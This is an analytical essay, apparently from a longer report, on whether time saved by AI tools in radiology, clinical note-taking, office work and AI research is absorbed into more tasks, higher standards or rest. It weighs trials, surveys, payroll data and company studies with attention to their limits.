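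The institute has close ties to the American College of Radiology, so it has reason to emphasise a shortage. But a co-author of the study that Cutler cited agrees that the study's findings don't describe current demand, and patients are waiting longer for results. *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers a study of 2.6 million scans of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The average time from scan to interpretation rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that turnaround times rose 177% over the ten years to 2024, with nearly all of the increase since 2022.

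AI hasn't yet saved radiologists much time, so their field doesn't show higher demand absorbing a large productivity gain from AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* estimates that about half of US radiologists use AI in some way. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains why the effect has been modest. Most of the tools she describes look for a single problem in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital where nobody has tested them. US regulators require a doctor to read the scan unless the software has passed much stricter tests, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

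Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. A tool that halved their reading time would save 18% of their hours, and a 22% increase in patients would use up that saving. The saving would be larger for the many radiologists who now work remotely and do little except read scans.

AI tools vary widely in how much time they save radiologists, if any. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist whose AI tool saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of the software's findings are real.

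The switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is a better example of absorption in radiology. Mousa cites a study of Vancouver General Hospital, where productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the change. The wait for emergency patients' X-ray results fell by half, from about three days. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%.

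Doctor visits didn't rise nearly as much, so each visit involved more imaging. This was an increase in volume if the unit of output is a scan, but a rise in standards if it is one patient's diagnosis. Whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice. Digital images were only part of the cause, because scanners also became cheaper and faster.

More work on each patient doesn't always lead to better care. In 1998 US regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Medicare paid doctors extra to use it, and by 2010 they were using it for about 74% of mammograms. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that clinics using the software carried out 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

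Newer AI has done much better in a large Swedish trial of breast screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues published the results in The Lancet Oncology in 2023 and The Lancet in 2026, and Boles Blogs summarises them. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support, in most cases by one radiologist. AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, slightly increased the number of cancers found, and reduced the number that appeared between screenings by 12%. Here a better service took much less labour, the opposite of what happened in the offices Attewell studied. American clinics would save less labour, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there.

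A 44% cut in reading work would let the same radiologists read 79% more mammograms. While patients wait hours for results and hospitals struggle to fill posts, managers have good reason to use that saving to clear the backlog. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity rather than replace radiologists, though the finding comes from a company that sells market data.

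The backlog protects radiologists' jobs only while each scan still needs a radiologist. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. Many radiologists dispute this. If regulators and insurers allowed software to read routine mammograms alone, more screening would create no extra reading work for radiologists, just as the extra calls people dialled themselves created no work for telephone operators.

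## Generative AI in offices and clinics

New machines affected typists and bank tellers over decades. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, but researchers have already tracked users of generative AI more closely than anyone tracked typists. They have recorded the minutes people spend on email, the seconds doctors spend on a note and the hours on the payroll. Few could measure how much work went into each email or note, so they know more about how much time people saved than about how people used it.

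### Microsoft's trial of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and video-meeting programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Copilot, and Microsoft asked the firms not to change who had access for six months.

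Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, although people answered about as many conversations as before and about as quickly. They spent as long as before in video meetings and in Word, and completed about as many documents.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that Copilot caused the change. How much time it saved is less clear, because Microsoft's logs count gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as time on email. A worker who checks her inbox every ten minutes while drafting a plan is recorded as emailing the whole time. If she starts checking it once an hour, her recorded email time falls sharply even if she reads no faster. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions. Microsoft's companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), puts the fall in time spent reading email at only half an hour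 a week.

Dillon and colleagues also give a larger estimate of 3.6 hours a week, a 31% cut, for workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They assume that only these regular users saved time. If occasional users did too, the true figure for regular users is lower.

Workers seem to have kept some of the time they saved for themselves. Time spent on email outside normal hours fell by 18 minutes a week, almost a quarter of the total reduction. During the working day, people gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least half an hour without email. This measure would also count a long break. Microsoft did not look at the content of anyone's work, so the trial can't show whether people wrote better documents, took on other tasks or rested.

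Workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else but spent no less time in them. People may have moved more discussion into meetings because automatic summaries made them more useful, which would be absorption. Or they may have been unable to shorten meetings without their colleagues' agreement. Dillon and colleagues think the need for agreement matters more, since the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, meeting time fell by a statistically significant amount at as many firms as it rose. Across dozens of firms, chance alone would produce a few of each.

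Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They also tested an early version, and most participants had only one or two close colleagues with access to it. A firm that gives everyone a stronger assistant might reorganise its work, and the trial provides little evidence about the effects of doing so.

### AI that drafts doctors' notes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the medical record, which the doctor then edits and signs. Hospital software logs how long doctors spend on notes and how many patients they see, so researchers can account for saved time more fully in clinics than in most offices.

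At least two groups have run randomised trials of AI scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA, reports one of them. For two months from November 2024, 238 doctors in 14 specialties used Microsoft's scribe DAX, a rival called Nabla, or neither. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a 24-week trial by Afshar and colleagues, in which 66 practitioners received a scribe called Abridge at randomly chosen times.

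Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, used a much larger sample but did not assign clinicians at random. They compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic hospitals between June 2023 and August 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compares 1,881 emergency visits that doctors wrote up using a scribe to about 8,500 others.

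| Study | Comparison | Time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial, Nabla | Doctors randomly assigned no scribe | 9.5% less |
| UCLA trial, DAX | Doctors randomly assigned no scribe | No clear change |
| Afshar and colleagues | Practitioners still waiting for the scribe | About 22 minutes less a day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Non-users at the same hospitals | 16 minutes less per eight-hour day |
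| Emergency department study | Visits without a scribe | 73 seconds less per visit |

24x7's *Evidence Grows, AI Scribe Accuracy Concerns Remain* reports that in the UCLA trial, doctors given the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, cut theirs by 18 seconds, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds a note. Doctors used it in only 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds each, close to the figure for the emergency department.

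A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes the same problem among 3,442 doctors. Scribe users' time per note fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.8, but non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7, so more than half of the apparent saving would probably have happened anyway.

Rotenstein and colleagues come closest to showing how doctors used the time saved by AI scribes. Time on documentation fell by 16 minutes per eight-hour day, but total time in the record system fell by only 13, so doctors may have spent the difference on other work in the system. They also saw half a patient more per week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*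 reports that after-hours work fell by about 3 minutes a day, with a margin of error that includes no change.

For a doctor who sees patients four days a week, saving 13 minutes a day adds up to about 54 minutes a week. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra half-visit uses 15 of those minutes. Perhaps another 12 were minutes the doctor would have spent working in the evening. That leaves about half an hour a week, which could have gone to listening to patients, other duties or a break. The researchers did not assess the quality of the notes or the effects on patients, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026).

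Doctors using AI scribes could apparently have seen more patients than they did. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that after 30 days with a scribe, clinicians agreed more readily that they could fit in another patient if urgently needed. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. These results come from a before-and-after survey, and people who volunteer to try a new tool may be inclined to like it.

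The UCLA trial also suggests that some of the benefit was easier work rather than saved time. Doctors using DAX saved no measurable time, but their workload ratings fell by about 40 points on a 400-point scale relative to the control group. They knew they had the scribe, so enthusiasm may explain part of the difference. If the difference is real, the tool made each hour of work easier, a benefit that would not appear in records of hours worked.

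Impressions of time saved are less reliable than logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to the software, or more than an hour over five days, while most doctors in the survey said they saved hours each week. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) found that nearly all of the physicians studied thought they had saved time, but the largest measured savings went to those who had started with the most documentation. Some of those physicians would probably have improved without a scribe, because an unusually heavy period tends to pass.

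### Danish workers and their pay records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) draw on a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard could not assign chatbots at random, but they could check workers' answers by linking them to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

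Users reported saving an average of 3% of their working hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. Savings measured from logs elsewhere are similar. Copilot users spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, about 3% of a 40-hour week, and scribes saved 16 minutes, about 3% of an eight-hour day.

Of the users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks and 29% on more of the same task. Only 7% mentioned breaks and 6% leisure. Respondents could give more than one answer, so these percentages are shares of people, not of the time saved. Someone who rested for 50 minutes and spent ten on other tasks could truthfully have mentioned only the other tasks.

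Humlum and Vestergaard compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. After its release, neither their pay nor their hours changed noticeably relative to non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction.

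If users really saved 3% of their hours and their paid hours fell by at most 2%, then at least a third of the saving did not reduce paid hours. The best estimate is that paid hours did not change, which would mean that none of the saving reduced them. Like any estimate from payroll hours, this gives only an upper limit on absorption.

Even users who reported saving more than an hour a day saw no change in earnings. An hour is an eighth of a working day, so if they had used the savings to work fewer paid hours at the same wage, their earnings should have fallen. Perhaps some exaggerated the savings, and others used the time to do more without getting a raise.

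The payroll records can miss when a salaried worker leaves early on Friday or finishes a report on Sunday. They also end in December 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now and few offices used AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Workers chose whether to use the tools, so users may have differed from non-users in other ways, but the two groups' pay had followed similar paths before ChatGPT, which makes the comparison more credible.

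### Longer hours in American time diaries

Wei Jiang and three co-authors reach a very different result in *AI and the Extended Workday*, which links higher AI exposure to longer hours. They analysed 124,385 single-day diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2004 to 2023, excluding the technology sector.

To measure each occupation's exposure to AI, the researchers took the most heavily cited AI patents each year and used one of OpenAI's GPT models to score how closely each patent matched the official description of the occupation's tasks. Management analysts and computer systems managers scored high, and barbers, dancers and meat packers scored low. Over the whole period, people in an occupation a quarter of the way from the top of the ranking worked 2.25 hours a week longer than people in one a quarter of the way from the bottom. The effect was about half as large when the researchers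 compared each occupation only with itself over time.

After ChatGPT appeared, the same difference in exposure was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours a week. That is more than a tenth of the average of 35.2 hours, while Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a change of 2% or more among people who used chatbots. Diaries include unpaid work at home that payroll records miss, and American employers may demand more than Danish ones, but these differences would have to be very large to reconcile the two results.

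But an occupation's exposure to AI doesn't show how many of its workers used it, and a patent may describe something that no firm ever sells. The diaries also cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, when most Americans did not yet use it at work. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. Suppose the more exposed occupation had 30 percentage points more users than the less exposed one. If only users worked longer, each of the extra users would have had to add 12.5 hours a week to produce a gap of 3.75 hours, which is hard to believe as an effect of chatbots in their first year.

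Other changes could have lengthened the workday in the same occupations. The pandemic sent many office workers home in 2020, and the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs. The diaries count work done at home but not commuting, so a manager who spent half of a saved commute working would show longer hours even if AI had no effect. Jiang and colleagues adjust for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year, but not for changes that affected an industry's managers and analysts and not its cleaners and drivers.

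They do offer evidence on why hours might grow. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more after 2020 where employers had more scope to use AI to monitor staff. A worker who stays at the keyboard because software monitors them works longer hours, but their reports may be no better than before. The link between exposure to AI and long hours was also stronger where workers had few other employers to choose from and where firms faced stiff competition. Competition could raise standards if customers come to expect better service, but it could also just push down prices so that firms need to sell more.

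### Activity logs, one company and the polls

ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks what employees do on their computers, reports larger changes. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares 10,584 workers in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145% and on business management by 94%, and it did not fall in any category of activity. Fortune's *AI isn't reducing workloads, it's straining employees* (2026) quotes the verdict that "AI does not reduce workloads".

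These figures are barely possible if taken literally. Fortune reports that the smallest increase in any category was 27%. If every part of an average day of 8 hours 44 minutes grew by that much, the day would last more than 11 hours. Yet the average workday across all of ActivTrak's data, which covers about 164,000 employees at 1,111 companies, became nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025, while the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%. Some of the 10,584 may have started a new job or moved to more computer-based work around the time they adopted AI, and ActivTrak describes no comparison group that would reveal this.

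The rest of the data also doesn't clearly show overwork. Productive time on Saturdays rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, but the share of employees at risk of burnout fell to 5%. Nearly one in four employees seemed to have unused capacity. ActivTrak calls this a risk of disengagement, and it might partly reflect time that AI had saved.

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed staff on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and held more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them, as Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace* notes.

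In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye described three changes. People took on work that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to the AI at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what used to be pauses. They also worked on several tasks at once, such as reviewing code while an AI agent ran in the background. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage saying that some people returned to tasks they had long put off because the AI could "handle them".

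People took on most of this by choice, and at first they found it exciting. Ye warned Counts that expectations can then shift, so that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". This is the office studies' clearest description of how saved time could lead to a higher standard. A worker chooses to do more, a manager gets used to it, and the next worker has to match it.

But the study covers a single company in an industry keen on AI, and the researchers had no similar company without AI to compare it with. They also did not measure how much longer people worked or whether the results got better. The study is good evidence that the process can happen, but it gives almost no indication of how common the process is.

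Two company polls offer weaker evidence still, because neither measured anyone's hours and both companies gain publicity from a striking number. Dubach (2026), in *Does AI mean the demand on labor goes up?*, cites an Upwork survey in which 77% of employees said that AI had added to their workload. Upwork runs a marketplace for freelancers, so it benefits if firms believe that their staff are overloaded. Kurtuy (2026), in *47% of Workers Use AI to Finish Work Early*, reports nearly the opposite from a February 2026 poll of 1,000 American workers by Novoresume, which sells résumé software. In that poll, 47% said they finish their work faster with AI and spend the rest of the day on personal activities without telling their employer.

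### Better work, more tasks or more checking

Of the ways workers use saved time within the working day, the evidence is strongest for extra tasks. Besides the 85% who moved on to other tasks, some Danish users took on new work that AI had created. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8% of users had such work when their employer did not promote AI, and about 17% when their employer did. For example, lawyers wrote company rules for using chatbots, and marketing staff refined prompts for product descriptions.

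Time spent on "other tasks" can still raise the standard of work, though. A teacher who plans lessons faster and then gives each pupil longer feedback has moved to another task, but if the unit of output is a year of teaching, she is now teaching to a higher standard. A survey that records only where the time went would also put it under "other tasks" if she joined a committee instead.

About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure its use followed legal and ethical rules. AI can create checking work even for people who don't use it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly because they had to watch for pupils using it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers 14 emergency departments, reports that doctors finished their notes hours earlier with an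 AI scribe but had to review, edit and legally sign each draft.

Checking AI drafts usually restores the old standard instead of raising it. If a doctor corrects a draft until it is as accurate as the notes she used to write herself, the time she spends checking reduces the productivity gain from the tool. The standard would rise only if she caught errors that she used to miss.

The gain can be negative when an AI scribe replaces a human one. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which emergency doctors made this switch. Their time in each adult patient's notes rose from 1.8 minutes to 4.3, and they typed more of the text themselves. The hospital may have saved a scribe's wages, but some of the work passed to a much better-paid doctor, as typing passed from secretaries to executives.

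There is less evidence that AI improves the quality of work. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluators scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair written by the AI and a clinician about the same appointment. The AI's notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI's notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners in the trial by Afshar and colleagues maintained the quality of their notes while billing codes became more accurate. Among Danish users, 53% said that chatbots had improved the quality of their work, but no one else assessed that work.

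Small improvements of this kind can hide a lot of absorption. Suppose a doctor spends 10% less time on a note, and the new note is fuller and would have taken 10% longer than the old one to write by hand. Her work per hour has then risen by 22%. With the tool, she could have written the old note in 18% less time, so she has used about 45% of the possible saving to write a fuller one. A study that measured only time would show a modest 10% saving.

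It is unclear whether notes usually become fuller. One study in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* found that emergency doctors' notes were shorter with a scribe. Length is also a poor measure of quality, because it may only reflect how the software writes, and the next doctor has to read every extra sentence. For the standard itself to have risen, hospitals or patients would have to expect fuller notes, and there is no sign that they have begun to.

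AI can also lower the quality of work. In the pilot that replaced human scribes, notes about children got worse. UCLA's doctors reported that their AI scribes "occasionally" made mistakes that could affect a patient's care. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University described a similar problem in offices, which they called "workslop". This is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or decipher it. In their survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with. The survey may overstate the problem, because BetterUp sells its services to employers who worry about it and because people may blame AI for careless work that a colleague would have sent anyway.

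Studies that follow only the users of a tool can still miss the time colleagues spend fixing workslop. If someone saves an hour by sending an unchecked report and a colleague spends two hours repairing it, the sender's records show a saving, but the team has worked an hour longer for the same result. The colleague may correctly say that AI has increased their workload, but the extra time went into bringing a poor report up to the old standard.

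## AI in software development and AI research

Software developers keep better records than most office workers. They store every change to a program and who made it, so anyone with access can count how much more code people produce with AI. It is much harder to tell whether the extra code makes the software better. Much of the detailed evidence comes from AI companies' studies of their own staff.

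### From first draft to release

A programmer usually submits a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging. AI can draft the change in minutes, but someone still has to test it, check it and fix any problems.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic (2025) reports in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* that staff used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated their productivity gain at 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a gain of 20%. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code.

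For almost every kind of task, staff said they spent somewhat less time and produced much more. But some spent much longer on tasks with Claude than they would have without it, generally because they were debugging and cleaning up its code or trying to understand code they hadn't written. Others tested more thoroughly, or kept working on problems they would once have dropped. Cleanup is extra work the tool creates, while thorough testing raises the standard, but both count as extra time in the survey.

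In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't. Respondents chose from bands 20 points wide, so if Anthropic averaged the midpoints, the true figure could be up to ten points higher or lower even if everyone answered accurately.

Claude was involved in 59% of their work, so the 27% comes to about 16% of everything they did. If this is a share of output, and someone who used to produce 100 units now produces 150, about 24 of the 50 extra units would be work that nobody would have done before.

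Some of this work raised the standard of existing software. Engineers wrote tests and documentation that they had found useful but too tedious to do by hand. They also fixed what they call "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised, hard-to-maintain code. These fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. Other work produced new things, such as interactive dashboards and extra experiments. Anthropic did not split the 27% between the two, so it is unclear from the study how much of the gain went into a higher standard.

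The survey was also not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic could not tell where people spent the time they saved. The models respondents used were much weaker than those of late 2026, which can do more of the testing and fixing themselves.

### Checking as a bottleneck

More than half of the engineers said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could check quickly. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it.

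The time spent checking code limits how much programmers gain from writing it faster. Suppose a change takes ten hours, seven to write and three to test and review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour but doesn't help with the rest, the change takes four hours and the programmer works 2.5 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the three hours of checking would remain, so the programmer would work only about 3.3 times as fast.

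More code also means more to review. An engineer who spent six hours a week on colleagues' pull requests would need ten hours to review 67% more of them with the same care. If she sticks to six hours, more changes get merged but each is reviewed less carefully. AI can do some of the reviewing, but then someone has to decide how far to trust it. Several of Anthropic's staff worried that they would lose the skills they need to supervise Claude if they stopped writing code themselves.

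The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day worked by the company's researchers. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. The figure measures how long agents ran, not how much work they did. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

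The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), "The jagged frontier", describes rapid but uneven improvement. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August.

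Researchers chose which tasks to hand over and may have chosen harder ones as their trust grew, so the doubling could understate how much the agents improved. But a 46% success rate means the agents failed or needed help on most of these tasks, and someone had to find out which ones. In September, OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell as researchers turned to coding agents instead, and one team stopped the sessions to use the saved time for other improvements to its systems.

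### Sixty hours saved, five hours gained

Companies often measure the benefit of AI by asking how long a finished task would have taken without it. This overstates the benefit when people use AI for tasks they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week. With AI, she finishes her usual work in 36 hours and spends the other four on extras, such as a dashboard and some small tools. The extras would have taken 60 hours without AI, but she values them only as much as five hours of her old work.

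| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on her old tasks | 40 ÷ 36 | 1.11 times |
| Value of her week's work | (40 + 5) ÷ 40 | 1.13 times |
| Speed on everything she now does | (40 + 60) ÷ 40 | 2.5 times |

She can truthfully say that AI saves her 60 hours a week, since her week's work would have taken 100 hours by hand. But nobody would have paid for those 60 hours, so the figure could mislead a manager into thinking that AI does the work of one and a half extra programmers. If she went back to her old output, she could work four fewer hours a week. She works the full 40 hours instead, so her absorption share is 100% of a possible saving of only four hours.

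Doing the extras is still a sensible choice, because four more hours on her usual tasks would have been worth about 4.4 hours of old work, slightly less than the five she expects from the extras. But if she has misjudged the extras and they are worth only two hours, the value of her week rises by just 5%, less than if she had stuck to her usual work.

According to METR (2026), for someone who divides their time well and knows how much AI speeds up each task, the gain in value lies between the speedup on old tasks and the speedup on new ones. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks".

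The three measures can be closer together than they are for this programmer. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits the day between writing documents and changing code, and AI makes code changes five times as fast. The work the engineer used to do in a day now goes 67% faster, while the work the engineer does in a day with AI would have taken three times as long without it. If the engineer needs both documents and code, and more of one can't easily make up for less of the other, the extra code is valuable enough to raise the value of the day's work by 124%.

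Extras can also raise the standard of an existing product. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives the examples of a dashboard to accompany a report and a more complex analysis than the report strictly needs. Readers may benefit from these additions, but much less than one would expect from the hours they would once have taken.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

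Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their own speedups, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

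The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. The 17% is roughly 0.11 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 5. METR points out that someone who asks Claude to translate one paragraph may get a fivefold speedup on that paragraph but not on the rest of their translation work.

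Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* suggests that Cadillac tasks may explain why large individual gains hardly appear in economic statistics. They probably explain part of the gap, but most workers report saving only a few per cent of their time, so there is no large individual gain to explain outside the jobs that use AI most.

METR's trials of experienced programmers had this problem too. The first trial measured a slowdown in early 2025, but the tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest. In the follow-up, some of the original developers worked about 18% faster with AI, according to the website Navigara, though the margin of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing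 to do such tasks by hand. Some told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit the AI, and that the quality of the finished work had changed. A trial that measures only time per task would miss both changes.

### Eight times the code, twice the progress

AI laboratories offer an unusual chance to compare extra work with its results, because they can test whether their models improve faster. A METR team reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks from August to October 2026 for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

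METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the reason, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

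In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest one large jump with no lasting change of pace, and that adding recent unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check the whole case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Other measures of AI's effect vary widely:

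| What increased | People and period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer | Anthropic, on adopting Claude Code | 1.7 times |
| Code merged per day | Anthropic, spring 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Speed, by workers' own estimate | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | 3 times |
| Value, by workers' own estimate | The same 349 workers | 1.4–2 times |
| Researchers' speed, by informal staff estimates | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | About 12 times |
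| Pace of model improvement | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | About 2 times |

The doubled pace of improvement is the best evidence that the extra work has real value, because it reflects what the models can do rather than how much their developers produce. But the tests mostly have clear answers, so they may not reflect progress on messier work. The amount of code also grew much faster than progress did.

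METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code still implies a large gain in research output. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed mix of code and other work. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. If they are making good use of eight times as much, they must be replacing other work with code. Using several standard economic models, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output.

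Kwa's argument depends on a line of code being as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which sceptics doubt. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion. One example from the online discussion of Kwa's note is a team that tests many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. The team would merge far more code without making a much better product.

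Code output can grow faster than progress without the extra code being wasted, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers may need to work about ten times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for the easiest ideas running out, which raises the figure to about ten.

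Each step depends on a rough assumption. Cotra points out that the result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, but those reports may measure speed on new tasks, which would inflate the figure. If the calculation is roughly right, most of the extra labour goes into waiting for computing power and solving harder problems. In the accounting used for the report-writing team, each discovery now takes more work. Someone who looked only at the hours could mistake this for a higher standard, although nobody has asked for better discoveries.

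For ordinary software, the best test would be whether products fail less often and reach users sooner. Neither Anthropic's staff study nor OpenAI's September report gives figures for defects, outages or the time from a request to a finished release. More tests and fewer failures in each release would be good evidence of a higher standard. If failures stayed level while the amount of code grew, much of the extra code would only add maintenance work.

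### Security when both sides have AI

AI can raise the standard for secure software even if customers ask for nothing new. Attackers can use the same tools as developers to search a program for flaws, so checking that used to be adequate may no longer be enough.

Suppose a company spends 100 hours a year looking for flaws in its program, and AI makes both its staff and its attackers five times as productive. The company could do its old audit in 20 hours, but attackers would be searching five times as thoroughly, so it would still have to spend 100 hours to keep up. The absorption share is 100%, and the company may be no safer than before.

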